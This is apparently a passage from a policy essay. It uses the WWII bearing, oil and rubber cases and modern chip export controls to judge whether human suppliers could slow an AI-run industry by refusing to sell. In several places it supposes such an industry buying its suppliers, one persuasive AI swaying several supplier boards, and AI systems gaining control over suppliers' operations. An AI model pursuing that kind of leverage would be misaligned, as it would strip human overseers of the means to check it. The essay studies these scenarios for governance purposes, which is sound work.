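### The raids on Schweinfurt

A ball bearing is a ring of hard steel balls held between two grooved rings, which lets a shaft turn with little friction. Aircraft, tanks and lorries need them. By late 1942 Britain's Ministry of Economic Warfare had worked out that 52% of Germany's bearings came from Schweinfurt, a Bavarian town of 60,000 people. The British official history, *The Strategic Air Offensive Against Germany 1939-1945* (Webster and Frankland, 1961), confirms that figure and finds that the ministry's information about the factories was largely correct. The ministry misjudged how well Germany could cope without them.

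On 17 August 1943, 200 American B-17 bombers attacked Schweinfurt and 36 were lost. In September the town made 35% as many bearings as before the raid. A second raid on 14 October did more damage but cost 62 of the 228 bombers, and another 138 came back damaged. The Americans could not sustain such losses, so they stopped flying that deep into Germany without fighter escorts, and nobody bombed Schweinfurt again for four months.

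Speer put one of his ablest officials, Philip Kessler, in charge of bearings, with priority over other industries for men and materials. Kessler's organisation ordered firms to declare all the bearings they held, with severe penalties for false returns. By 9 November it had found, to everyone's surprise, that firms using bearings had six to twelve months' supply of nearly every type, even allowing for planned growth in arms production. They reported eight million bearings, and Kessler's staff sent four and a half million to firms that were short.

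The ministry in London had assumed that firms kept far less. It had also expected Germany to need nine months to build new machines for making bearings, but four were enough. It overestimated how much bombs damage machinery, too. Roofs and walls collapsed, but in the later raids only a tenth of the machines were seriously damaged. Engineers redesigned equipment to use *plain bearings*, simple sleeves in which the shaft slides on a film of oil. Kessler moved production into smaller plants elsewhere, and by the time the Royal Air Force bombed Schweinfurt in February 1944, he had moved a third of its resources away.

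Further raids that spring hit bearing plants in Berlin, Stuttgart and the Austrian town of Steyr. By April 1944 Germany was making half as many bearings as before, but output was back to its old level by the autumn. The Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the attacks had any measurable effect on essential war production.

The stocks alone could account for this. German factories made about three-quarters of the bearings Germany used, so halving their output would cut the country's supply by about 38%. Six months' stock would cover that loss for 16 months, and output stayed below half for much less time than that. The calculation treats all bearings as interchangeable, but one missing type could prevent an aircraft from being finished, however many others the factory had. Redistributing the stocks and buying from Sweden helped with these shortages.

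Sweden supplied some types of bearing that Germany made too few of or could not make at all. The Swedish firm SKF owned the largest German bearing company, and its Gothenburg factory provided about an eighth of Germany's supply. Britain had already obtained a limit on Sweden's bearing exports to Germany. Of all the measures against German bearings, this was the most like a supplier's refusal to sell, but it was easy to evade because it limited the value of the exports and not the types. After the October raid SKF agreed at once to send the types Germany needed most. In May 1944 the American government authorised an envoy to spend $30 million buying up all of SKF's production, according to a wire report of the time, *Swedish Ball-Bearings*. A stricter agreement followed in June, and SKF stopped exporting to Germany in October, when German production had already recovered.

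Some substitutes were poor. In Britain and Germany, bearings made from domestic materials instead of Swedish steel failed much more often. In Britain, these failures grounded many aircraft when the Royal Air Force badly needed them, according to Naked Capitalism's *The Economics of Neutrality in World War II* (2019).

### Would repeated raids have worked?

Speer, who knew German industry better than almost anyone, told interrogators after the war that continued attacks on bearings would have critically weakened arms production after two months and stopped it after four. In an interrogation reproduced in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), he also said that bombing the chemical industry alone could have left Germany defenceless, and he named bearings and power stations as targets of the same kind.

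Webster and Frankland do not believe Speer's post-war claim. Speer warned Hitler of a standstill in October 1943, before the census, when nobody in Berlin knew how many bearings the factories held. The head of the German aircraft inspectorate disagreed with the post-war claim, and Speer's deputy Karl Saur seems to have eventually disagreed too. The American official history also concluded that German stocks were too large for even the most successful bombing to affect aircraft output much. The American team that studied the bearing industry refused to give an opinion on the question.

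The figures support the official historians. If the Allies had shut every bearing factory in Germany on one day and kept them shut, arms makers could have kept going for six to twelve months, and new machines took four months. The Allies would also have had to bomb the new factories, including small ones whose locations they did not know, when they could not sustain another raid even on Schweinfurt. Speer's estimate of four months might still have been right for particular types of bearing, since stocks of those were smaller than average.

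Sir Arthur Harris, who led the British bomber force, warned in 1942 that Germany might have larger stocks of ball bearings than the experts supposed and might get more from Sweden. He was right. He dismissed such industries as "panacea" targets, and the episode hardened him against attacking oil plants too, though the experts' advice on oil was much sounder.

### The attack on synthetic fuel

Germany had little oil of its own, so before the war it built plants to make petrol from coal. The main process mixes powdered coal with heavy oil and forces hydrogen into it at several hundred times atmospheric pressure and around 450°C. This breaks the coal's large molecules into the small ones that make up petrol. In 1944 thirteen synthetic plants made nearly all of Germany's aviation fuel, and three more made the rest. Wells in Romania and Hungary supplied about a quarter of Germany's liquid fuel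 in 1943.

American bombers first attacked the synthetic fuel plants on 12 May 1944 and returned on 28 May. The main campaign began after the Normandy landings on 6 June. The Strategic Bombing Survey gives the output of aviation fuel for April, July and September. The figures for the other months in this table are rounded from German records, which differ slightly between accounts.

| Month of 1944 | Aviation fuel from synthetic plants | Events |
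|---|---|---|
| April | 175,000 tons | Allies resume bombing of Romanian refineries |
| May | about 156,000 | First two attacks on synthetic plants |
| June | about 52,000 | Main campaign begins |
| July | 30,000 | Bombers have now hit every major plant |
| August | 12,000 to 17,000 | Soviet army takes the Romanian oilfields |
| September | 5,000 | Output is 3% of April's |

Output recovered somewhat in November and December but stayed at a fraction of its earlier level.

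Germany had built up its fuel stocks during 1943 through economies and new plants, and its aviation fuel stocks were at or near their wartime peak when the attacks began, according to 429sqn.ca's *The Oil Objective of Bomber Command*. They came to roughly 570,000 tons, or three to four months' use. Germany made them last about six months by cutting consumption and using what the damaged plants still produced. Aircraft makers ran new engines for half an hour before delivery instead of two hours, and the air force cut pilot training, which was already short. The German offensive in the Ardennes in December depended on capturing Allied fuel. When that failed, many tank units ran out of fuel.

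Germany repaired the plants quickly. Hitler's government put Edmund Geilenberg in charge, and he had up to 350,000 people repairing, moving and rebuilding plants. At Leuna, the largest, several thousand workers had part of the works running about ten days after the first raid. After the second, on 28 May, production restarted within a week and reached 75% of capacity in early July. Bombers shut the plant again on 7 July. It restarted two days later, reached 53% by 19 July, and shut again the next day.

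If the Allies had stopped there, Leuna would probably have been close to full output within two months. Instead they attacked it 22 times before the end of the war, about once every two weeks, and dropped 18,328 tons of bombs on it, compared with about 12,000 tons on the whole bearing industry. Leuna's output averaged 9% of capacity from the first attack to the end of the war. In January 1945 General Eisenhower again released heavy bombers from the land battle to hit oil plants that were coming back into use, according to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

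Moving the fuel plants out of the bombers' reach would have taken much longer than repairing them. Their gas generators, compressors and thick-walled pressure vessels formed one connected system, so they were harder to disperse than the separate machines of a bearing factory, which a firm could divide among a dozen sheds. Geilenberg's underground plants were still unfinished when Germany surrendered, about a year after the first raid.

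Germany also had little left to substitute for synthetic fuel, which was already its replacement for imported oil. Many lorries ran on gas from burning wood, but aircraft engines needed petrol of a particular quality. Germany accepted 3,375 fighters from its factories in September 1944, the most in any month of the war, but aviation fuel fell to 5,000 tons that month. Because aircraft use up fuel as they fly, the shortage grounded existing aircraft as well as new ones.

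The fuel plants also made much of Germany's nitrogen, which explosives and fertiliser both need. As nitrogen output fell from 75,000 tons a month to about 20,000, officials cut the less urgent use first, as Olson would have predicted. Farming received 54% of the nitrogen in the 1943–44 crop year, and the government planned to give it 25% the next year and then nothing. This protected explosives for some months, but by the end of 1944 there was hardly any nitrogen left to take from farmers, and munitions makers were mixing rock salt into the explosive in shells.

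The fuel shortage was only one cause of Germany's collapse. From September 1944 the Allies also wrecked the railways and canals, which cut off coal from much of the country. By early 1945 the collapse of transport had probably done more than the lack of fuel to halt German factories. The fall in aviation fuel is easier to attribute to the attacks on oil plants, since most of it came before the heavy attacks on transport.

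The Allies also never bombed a smaller target, the single German plant that made ethylene dibromide, although they knew about it. The chemical was an ingredient in the lead additive that German aviation petrol needed. A forum thread, *The Secret Horsepower Race by Calum Douglas (and piston engine discussion)*, quotes the Survey's verdict that this was a major missed opportunity. Collier's question to Cotra about obscure components applies here too, since planners who spent years studying bearings and oil passed over an input with only one supplier.

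### American rubber

Between December 1941 and March 1942 Japan conquered Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, and with them about 90% of the world's natural rubber. The United States had used about 775,000 tons in 1941, mostly for tyres. The government had been stockpiling since 1940, and at the end of 1941 the country held about 533,000 tons, enough for a little over eight months at that year's rate of use. American factories made about 8,000 tons of synthetic rubber in 1941, mainly special kinds for hoses and seals, and almost none suitable for tyres.

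The German company I.G. Farben had already developed a synthetic tyre rubber around 1930 by joining two chemicals, butadiene and styrene, into long chains. Standard Oil of New Jersey held American rights to some of the patents. Twelve days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Standard Oil and the four largest American rubber firms agreed to share patents and results, and they soon adopted a single recipe. The American government paid for the plants, which the companies ran. Firestone made the first bale with that recipe in April 1942.

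Butadiene was the harder ingredient to supply, and the rubber needed about three tons of it for every ton of styrene. Companies could make it from petroleum or alcohol. Most planners preferred petroleum, but that process needed equipment that was also in demand for making aviation fuel. Plants that used alcohol, much of it from grain, therefore came into production earlier and supplied most of the butadiene in 1943.

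In September 1942 a committee under the financier Bernard Baruch reported that the United States would run out of rubber before synthetic plants could replace it. The committee estimated that by January 1944 the army and other essential users would need 211,000 tons more than the stock and expected imports could provide, even if private cars got no new tyres.

| Year | Synthetic rubber made | All new rubber used | Natural rubber in stock at year's end |
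|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 8,000 tons | 781,000 tons | 533,000 tons |
| 1942 | 22,000 | 394,000 | 423,000 |
| 1943 | 232,000 | 488,000 | 140,000 |
| 1944 | 763,000 | 711,000 | 94,000 |
| 1945 | 820,000 | 799,000 | 119,000 |

American output of synthetic rubber caught up with the country's needs in the first half of 1944, a little over two years after Japan took the rubber plantations. Output grew 34-fold between 1942 and 1944, doubling about every five months. The plants cost around $700 million, perhaps a third of one per cent of American economic output in 1944, and a large economy can expand an industry that small much faster than it can grow as a whole.

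The stock would not have lasted that long without rationing. If Americans had kept using rubber at the 1941 rate, the stock and the 283,000 tons imported in 1942 would have run out within weeks of the start of 1943, when synthetic plants still supplied only a small share of the country's needs. Instead, they halved their use in 1942. The government began rationing tyres in January, stopped carmakers from building civilian cars in February, and later set a national speed limit of 35 miles an hour. In December it extended petrol rationing to the whole country, mainly to save tyres. A public collection of old tyres, boots and hot-water bottles brought in hundreds of thousands of tons of scrap, which factories reclaimed for less demanding products.

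Synthetic rubber built up more heat than natural rubber as a tyre flexed, so large lorry and aircraft tyres still needed a good deal of natural rubber, and factories kept the remaining stock for those. Imports from Ceylon (now Sri Lanka), Liberia and Latin America continued, at about 55,000 tons in 1943.

Germany entered the war with only two or three months' stock of rubber but had already built synthetic plants. One of them, at Hüls, closed for a month after an American raid in June 1943 and took seven months to return to full production. The rubber plants took few direct hits in the summer of 1944, but the harm lasted longer because synthetic rubber had its own chokepoint, the supply of gas from other plants. Schkopau, the largest rubber plant, got its hydrogen from Leuna and lost production when Leuna closed, and Hüls used gas from fuel plants in the Ruhr. By the end of 1944 Germany was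 making 2,000 tons of synthetic rubber a month, a sixth of its peak output.

### What decided each case

| | German bearings | German aviation fuel | American rubber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock in hand | 6 to 12 months | 3 to 4 months | 8 months |
| Replacement time | 4 months for new machines, about a year for full output | Weeks to repair a plant, more than a year to move it out of danger | A little over 2 years |
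| Substitutes | Plain bearings, Swedish imports | Almost none for aircraft | Scrap, and less civilian driving |
| Was the pressure sustained? | No, a four-month pause after October 1943 | Yes, for about eleven months | Yes, for more than three years |
| Effect on the war effort | None that the Survey could measure | Severe | Small, at a high cost to civilians |

Germany's stocks of bearings were large enough to cover the shortfall even without plain bearings or Swedish help, so Schweinfurt is weaker evidence for substitution than Olson suggested. Sustained attacks would have mattered only if they had outlasted the stocks and also destroyed the replacement factories.

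The attacks on aviation fuel succeeded mainly because the Allies kept repeating them. German workers could restore a plant in weeks, but the bombers returned before the repairs were finished. Neither of Olson's conditions for easy substitution held, because the bombing removed nearly the whole supply and the German air force had already given up most of the flying it could spare. Olson used German synthetic fuel to illustrate how an economy can reach the limits of substitution.

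The rubber case supports Olson best. The United States lost almost all its supply for longer than Germany faced either of its shortages, and rubber took the longest of the three to replace. But civilian driving used so much rubber that cutting it made eight months' stock last until the synthetic plants were ready. A poorer country with few private cars could not have saved as much, and one with no chemical industry could not have built the plants.

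### Bombing and refusing to sell

A refusal to sell is easier to reverse than a bombing campaign because it leaves the supplier's factories standing. If the supplier relents, or a government forces it to sell, shipments can resume within weeks, as China's magnet exports did in 2025. A refusal also costs less to keep up than bombing, which requires new raids every two weeks.

Suppliers who refuse to sell cannot stop the buyer from building its own factories. The oil campaign worked because the Allies bombed the replacement plants as well as the original ones. Japan could hold the rubber plantations indefinitely but could not stop the synthetic rubber plants in Ohio. Rubber is therefore the closest of the three cases to an embargo on an AI-run industry, and it suggests that an embargo on one well-understood material would delay such an industry by about two years.

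That estimate is too short for lithography machines. German engineers had made bearings and synthetic fuel for years, so they were restoring production they already understood. American chemists had the German recipe for rubber and some experience with it. An industry that had never made an EUV mirror would start with less knowledge, as China's attempt to build an EUV machine shows.

In a fast-growing industry, stocks run out sooner and a stoppage loses more growth. Germany tripled its arms output in a little over two years, largely by using idle capacity better, but neither its economy nor America's doubled every year. In an industry that did, a stock of rubber or a similar material that would last eight months at the initial rate of use would run out in just under seven. If the replacement took two years and the industry could not reduce its use of the material, it would stand still for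 about seventeen months and lose about 1.4 doublings.

Rationing would also do more harm to an AI-run industry than it did to wartime economies. The United States saved rubber by making civilians drive less, and German officials saved nitrogen by taking it from farmers. These cuts hardly reduced weapons output in the short run. An industry that reinvests nearly everything has few uses it can cut without slowing its growth. If it reserved scarce magnets for its most important robots, for example, it would build fewer robots overall. Olson counted substitution as a success when a country could go on fighting, but an AI-run industry might keep every existing factory running during an embargo and still miss a doubling or two in size while it worked on a replacement for the missing supply.

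## Whether human suppliers could refuse together

The losses worked out so far happen only if suppliers refuse to sell. The companies and governments that control each input would make that decision, and who they are depends on where the AI-run industry develops.

### Which bloc the industry is in

An AI-run industry based in the United States and allied countries would be in the same bloc as ASML, Zeiss, TSMC and the big turbine makers. To deny it their products, governments would have to act against an industry on their own territory that pays them taxes and employs their voters. The industry would still depend on China for magnets, solar wafers and battery materials. An AI-run industry in China would have those supplies but no EUV machines and few leading-edge chips.

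| Where the industry is | What outsiders could withhold | Who would have to refuse | How soon it would hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and allies | Magnets, refined rare earths, solar wafers, battery materials | The Chinese government | Weeks to months |
| China | EUV machines and servicing, leading-edge chips, the largest gas turbines | The United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan and others | A year to several years |
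| A neutral country, such as a Gulf state | Nearly everything but energy | Both blocs | Weeks to months |
| Both blocs | Very little | Both blocs, each against its own half | Depends on the input |

The last column differs because China mostly sells components, while the Western bloc's strongest chokepoints are tools. China could therefore hurt an American industry quickly, for the two or three years it takes to build magnet factories, while the West could hurt a Chinese industry only slowly, though probably for longer.

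The Chinese case may be more important. In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to build the most capable AI and still dominate industry. Robots, cheap energy and a government willing to build quickly might together matter more than having the best model.

An industry split between the two blocs would face neither barrier. It could make robots in China, where the magnets are, and keep its computing in America. Either government could still disrupt it by cutting the connection between the two countries, because the robots would rely on instructions from abroad. American rules had begun to cover remote use of chips by late 2026.

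### What refusing would cost the suppliers

Sellers usually want to sell, and an industry facing an embargo could afford to pay a great deal. Suppose it produces $1 trillion a year but would produce $2 trillion if it had a missing input. It would gain from paying anything up to $1 trillion a year for that input. All the standard EUV machines that ASML expects to make in 2026 cost under $18 billion at current prices. Few boards would turn down ten times that price unless their government made them.

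Companies also lobby against rules that would make them refuse sales. In 2025 Nvidia campaigned, with White House backing, against a bill that would have given American customers first claim on its chips, and Congress dropped the bill from that year's defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Senator Jim Banks, who wrote the bill, says Nvidia spent $5 million fighting it. A company has less reason to lobby once it has lost the market anyway. Nvidia has since told investors to expect no revenue from China, and in late November 2026 it came out in favour of some limits. ASML still gets about a fifth of its revenue from China, so it has more to lose.

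The buyer can also retaliate by withholding its own exports. In 2024 China banned sales of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States in response to wider American chip controls, and its rare-earth licensing in 2025 helped make Washington back down, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). Washington's concessions included a one-year suspension of its *affiliates rule*, which had extended export restrictions from blacklisted companies to the firms they own. The rule had been in force from 29 September to 9 November 2025. China promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*.

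In such an exchange, the side whose customers run out of supplies first has to give way. Carmakers had about seven weeks' stock of rare-earth parts, while Chinese chip factories could have run for years on the machines they already had. An AI-run industry that controlled China's refineries would have the same advantage. One in America might have a different advantage, since its suppliers would probably be using AI themselves. If a toolmaker's design software, scheduling and fault-finding all ran on systems that the industry controlled, the toolmaker would lose them by refusing to sell.

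### Suppliers that AI already runs

Refusal may be hardest to organise at the start, when AI systems direct human workers. In Forethought's account, this stage requires better thinking but not better robots, so it could come early and spread quickly, though regulation and the pace at which people adapt could slow it. A company whose workers take an AI's advice through their phones still has human owners, a human workforce and an ordinary bank account, so ASML would have no obvious reason to start treating it differently. Yet Forethought expects this stage to raise output about tenfold, or 3.3 doublings, before any embargo would seem necessary.

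An AI that coordinates work across many sites could end up planning production at a toolmaker as well as at its customers, so both would be taking the same advice. The toolmaker's owners could still vote to stop shipments, but they would depend on the AI to tell them who the customers were and what a stoppage would do.

An AI-run industry might also buy its suppliers. Cotra points out that if some part of the chip industry automates too slowly, AI companies can try to take over that work. GE Vernova is paying $9 billion for Trench, which would be a modest sum for an AI-run industry producing $1 trillion a year. Governments review foreign takeovers of such firms but scrutinize domestic buyers less.

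Cotra also expects a period in which nobody is sure whether the AIs could manage alone, because people will still do scattered tasks and it will be unclear how easily AIs could replace them. If suppliers waited for proof that the industry no longer needed people, their refusal would come too late.

### What leaked through the American chip controls

The closest modern test of a joint refusal is the American attempt, begun in October 2022, to keep advanced AI chips from China. A year later the United States lowered the performance limits for exported chips, because Nvidia had designed chips to fall just under them, and extended the restrictions to Chinese-owned companies abroad. Chinese buyers saw the restrictions coming and had time to prepare.

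Chinese companies stocked up before export controls tightened. China accounted for 8% of ASML's machine sales in the first quarter of 2023 and 46% in the third, when new Dutch licensing rules for immersion machines took effect. ASML said it was mostly filling old orders, but its Chinese customers had good reason to take delivery. Chinese companies also bought almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, a chip weakened to comply with US export rules, before Washington restricted it in April 2025. Those chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s.

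Smuggling brought in more, 660,000 H100-equivalents by the middle estimate in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). On the export side, the report adds up the cases in indictments and press reports, which come to nearly 300,000, and scales up the total on the assumption that the public learns of about a quarter of such shipments. This gives a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplies the number of sellers by the amount each seemed to handle, which gives a median of 700,000.

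The agreement is somewhat reassuring, though both methods rely on the same few newspaper investigations. The most uncertain number is the share of smuggling that is discovered, which Epoch AI puts anywhere from 10 to 80%. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, but Epoch AI built its count of sellers on that work, so the two estimates are not independent. Customs figures provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China.

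A few large operations seem to account for much of the chip smuggling. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people associated with the server maker Super Micro over a scheme to divert $2.5 billion of American technology to China. If the allegations are right, the scheme could have handled chips with the combined computing power of around 140,000 Nvidia H100s.

Chinese firms could rent chips legally, and probably got more computing that way than from smuggling. Until November 2026 a company in Singapore or Malaysia could buy the best American chips without a licence and let Chinese firms use them over the internet. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a newsletter post from May 2026, estimates that about 9 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 were available to rent somewhere. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had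 forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing would come from overseas data centres and another 7% from smuggling, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*.

A supplier that may want to refuse later is much better off renting out its chips than selling them, because it can still switch off rented chips.

### What the controls achieved

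The US government itself licensed many chip sales to China. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that applications to sell certain chips to China would be denied, and required each to be judged separately. It allowed shipments of a product to China to reach half of its American sales. Between December 2025 and May 2026, US officials approved the sale of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Many probably never shipped, since Nvidia said in August that its sales to Chinese data centres were near zero. The Chinese government had also discouraged some purchases.

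Even so, the controls seem to have worked to some extent. China has received about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022, but it used to provide a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. If it had received that share of the world's AI computing power, it would now have 2 to 2.5 times as much. World computing power grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, so at that pace the controls have set China back by nine months to a year. This estimate is crude. It attributes to the controls the loss of purchases that Beijing itself blocked, and it leaves out rented chips, which make the real setback smaller.

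Smuggling increased China's stock by about half, which is equivalent to around five months at the same pace. That matters, but it is much smaller than the embargo's effect.

Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that the controls on chipmaking tools also make it more costly for China to produce chips at scale. Feith, who supports the controls, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

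The rules tightened again on 16 November 2026. Sellers now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, and overseas data centres that serve companies from China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must identify who is using them, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach three more measures to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century:

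- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require a way to track where exported chips are.
- The Match Act would press the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chipmaking tools further, and let Washington impose the controls itself if negotiations fail.

None of them was law yet, and the president's commitment was doubtful. In November Trump suggested allowing Blackwell sales to China in two or three years, once those chips are no longer the best, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That is a reasonable compromise in ordinary trade policy, but an industry that doubles every year would double two or three times during the delay and then be supplied again.

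### The Cold War embargo

The longest joint refusal on record lasted from 1950 to 1994, when the United States and its allies restricted sales to the Soviet bloc. They did so through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which had 17 members by the end and was based on an informal agreement, not a treaty. Any member could block an exception to the list of banned goods, but each government enforced the list on its own companies.

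The usual view is that CoCom delayed Soviet technology without stopping it, and American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, a think-tank paper on today's chip controls, agrees. Computers are the clearest case. In the early 1970s Soviet-bloc factories began making the Ryad series, which copied a family of IBM machines launched in 1964. In the mid-1980s American intelligence analysts judged that Soviet copies of Intel and Motorola chips were about five years behind the originals. The number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years, so the lag equalled about two and a half doublings.

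CoCom caused only part of that lag. Soviet chip factories had poor yields, and an industry that copies its rivals' last product is always behind, with or without an embargo. The lag is better read as an upper limit on what CoCom achieved in chips.

The best-known breach involved two respectable companies in member countries. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway supplied the Soviet Union with computer-controlled machines for milling ship propellers, in a deal worth about $17 million. The US government blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived. Western governments learned of the sale only after delivery.

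An embargo on an AI-run industry would be harder than CoCom's embargo on the Soviet bloc, which was poor, traded little with the West and had obvious borders. An AI-run industry would be rich, would already be a customer of all the suppliers, and might have offices near theirs.

### Why a refusal might hold

Chips got past the export controls because they are small and Nvidia sells them by the million, often through server makers. Lithography machines are large, and far fewer are sold. Hundreds of thousands of chips reached China, but the refusal to supply it with complete EUV machines has apparently held for eight years. Chinese engineers have only obtained parts and recruited former ASML employees.

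A middleman who obtained an EUV machine would need ASML's help each time it broke, so ASML could refuse repairs even if it had been too late to stop the sale. The Match Act originally banned toolmakers from servicing restricted machines in China. After changes that Eastland calls a small win for the toolmakers, they will need American permission instead.

ASML and the turbine makers have queues of several years, so a government that asked for their order books would see a customer's plans well before the machines were running.

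A joint refusal is much more likely to hold at chokepoints with few suppliers than at those with many. If several firms make the same thing, all of them have to refuse, because the buyer needs only one to sell. Suppose each supplier independently has an 80% chance of refusing. The chance that three turbine makers all refuse is 0.8³, or 51%. For the dozen mills that make transformer steel, it is 7%.

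Suppliers that each make a different essential part are in the opposite position. The buyer of an EUV machine needs ASML, Zeiss and Trumpf to cooperate and has no alternative suppliers, so the embargo holds if any one of the three refuses. If each has an 80% chance of refusing, the embargo has a 1 − 0.2³, or 99%, chance of holding. If each has only a 50% chance, the figure is still 88%. This is the arithmetic behind AI Impacts' argument that an AI would struggle to win over everyone it needs in chipmaking.

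The 99% is too optimistic, because it holds only if the three decisions are independent. One European government under enough pressure, or one very persuasive AI talking to all three boards, could sway all three decisions at once, and the figure would fall back towards 80%. Zeiss also could not single out one of ASML's customers without ASML's cooperation, so if it refused on its own, it would cut off the supply of EUV machines to everyone, including the human producers who would need them for a surge.

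The case for refusal is therefore strong for EUV lithography, reasonable for large turbines and weak for most other supplies. But refusing to supply EUV machines takes years to harm the AI-run industry.

### Using chip supply as a deliberate brake

Some writers would use the concentration of chipmaking to slow AI down before any AI-run industry exists. *Slowing Moore's Law*, an early essay of this kind by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, proposes that governments could postpone simulated human brains, which would need enormous computing power, by regulating chip factories. At the time, fewer than 14 companies made most of the world's chips. Only five could make the newest generation, while 20 could make a generation from about a decade earlier.

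Gwern argues that regulation would slow progress even if it pushed chipmaking into many small factories that nobody could monitor. Big factories are far cheaper per chip, so scattering production would itself raise prices and slow progress, which is what the regulators want. Gwern also notes that nobody has tested how robust the trend in chips is, because governments have subsidised it for sixty years. He leaves open whether anyone should try this, since more expensive computing would hurt poor countries most.

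In late 2025, the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work towards superintelligence, published a much more detailed plan, a draft international agreement that the United States and China would lead. Anyone who owns AI chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to move them into facilities that inspectors monitor. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to those facilities, and members would not supply chips or chipmaking tools to countries outside the agreement. The draft also limits the computing used to train any model and restricts research that would make training more efficient.

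The draft avoids several weaknesses of an embargo aimed at one buyer. Nobody has to decide which customers are AI-run, and resale is pointless if every large group of chips is under inspection. The draft also covers existing chips, which a ban on new ones would not, because governments could switch them off in monitored facilities.

The drawback is that everyone gives up the computing, including people who might want it for a production surge. The two governments that would have to lead are currently withholding chips and minerals from each other. They would need to trust the inspections, but neither the equipment nor the practice exists at present. Nvidia's software for locating its chips covered somewhat more than 100,000 of them at the end of November 2026, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking*. Enforcing either kind of brake would require something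 similar on nearly all of the chips.

### When refusal would have to start

Warning helps the buyer twice, by giving it time to fill its warehouses and to start work on a replacement. If an industry doubles every year and an input is a component that takes R years to replace, the number of doublings it loses is about

R − w − t

where w is how many years before the cut-off it began building the replacement, and t is how long its stock lasts. Take R as three years, roughly the figure for magnets.

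| Warning | Stock when supply stops | Doublings lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months of current use | 2.6 |
| 1 year | 2 years | 0.7 |
| 2 years | 5 years | None |

Two years' notice would be enough to make the embargo harmless, and democracies seldom manage to give less. The United States announced a worldwide licensing rule for AI chips in January 2025, to take effect that May, and dropped it days before the deadline. Chinese firms had been openly renting capacity in overseas data centres, and the United States did not close that gap until November 2026, four years after the first controls. An industry that doubled every year would have grown 16-fold in those four years.

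For a joint refusal to work, its rules would have to be written beforehand. Licences would already have to be required for the few products that matter, and the trigger would have to be something officials could observe, such as a customer ordering far more magnets than its motor factories can use, or a chipmaker replacing its maintenance crews with robots. A trigger based on the AI's intentions would be useless, because nobody could agree on when it had been met.

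The deadline for refusing depends on how soon the suppliers automate their own operations. Once AI does the planning and repairs at ASML or Zeiss, a board that voted to stop shipments would need the AI to carry out the order. If Cotra is right about how quickly the AI industry will automate itself, the suppliers would have to refuse within about two years of AI systems becoming able to run their factories, and preferably before, while they still employ enough people who know how to run them without AI.

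## Denial compared with a human production surge

Governments that cannot organise a joint refusal to supply the AI-run industry could still raise their own factories' output, which needs far less cooperation from abroad. The time gained would depend on how far and how quickly human production can rise.

### How large past surges were

The largest surge on record is American arms production in the Second World War. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reproduces estimates by Raymond Goldsmith, an economist at the War Production Board, that US output of combat munitions rose 28-fold at constant prices, from $1.5 billion in 1940 to $42 billion in 1944. *The Production Record*, a chapter of the official air force history, reports that US output of military aircraft over the same period rose 16-fold by number and 45-fold by weight, because the planes got bigger.

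The table converts these and other surges into years bought, using the formula T log₂ S from the section on growth.

| Surge | Time taken | Factor | Years bought if the AI-run industry doubles every 0.75 years | Every 1.2 years | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US military aircraft, by weight, 1940–44 | 4 years | 45 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 22 |
| US munitions, 1940–44 | 4 years | 28 | 3.6 | 5.8 | 19 |
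| US military aircraft, by number, 1940–44 | 4 years | 16 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 16 |
| German munitions, 1940–44 | 4 years | 2.8 | 1.1 | 1.8 | 6.0 |
| US artillery shells (155 mm), 2022–26 | About 4 years | 2.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 5.5 |
| French artillery shells (155 mm), 2022–26 | 4 years | 2 | 0.75 | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Total US output, 1939–44 | 5 years | 1.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 3.8 |

The times in the last column are too long because they assume that every doubling takes four years. In Binder's transition model, the first doubling takes roughly that long and later ones are faster. If the first took 4.3 years, the second 2.3 and the rest 1.2 each, the industry would match the American munitions surge after about 10 years, not 19.

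The American increases are so large partly because the country started from almost nothing. Smithsonian magazine's *300,000 Airplanes* gives figures of 921 warplanes built in 1939 and 96,318 in 1944, which would be a 105-fold increase. Britain and the Soviet Union, which had rearmed earlier, only tripled their munitions output between 1940 and 1944.

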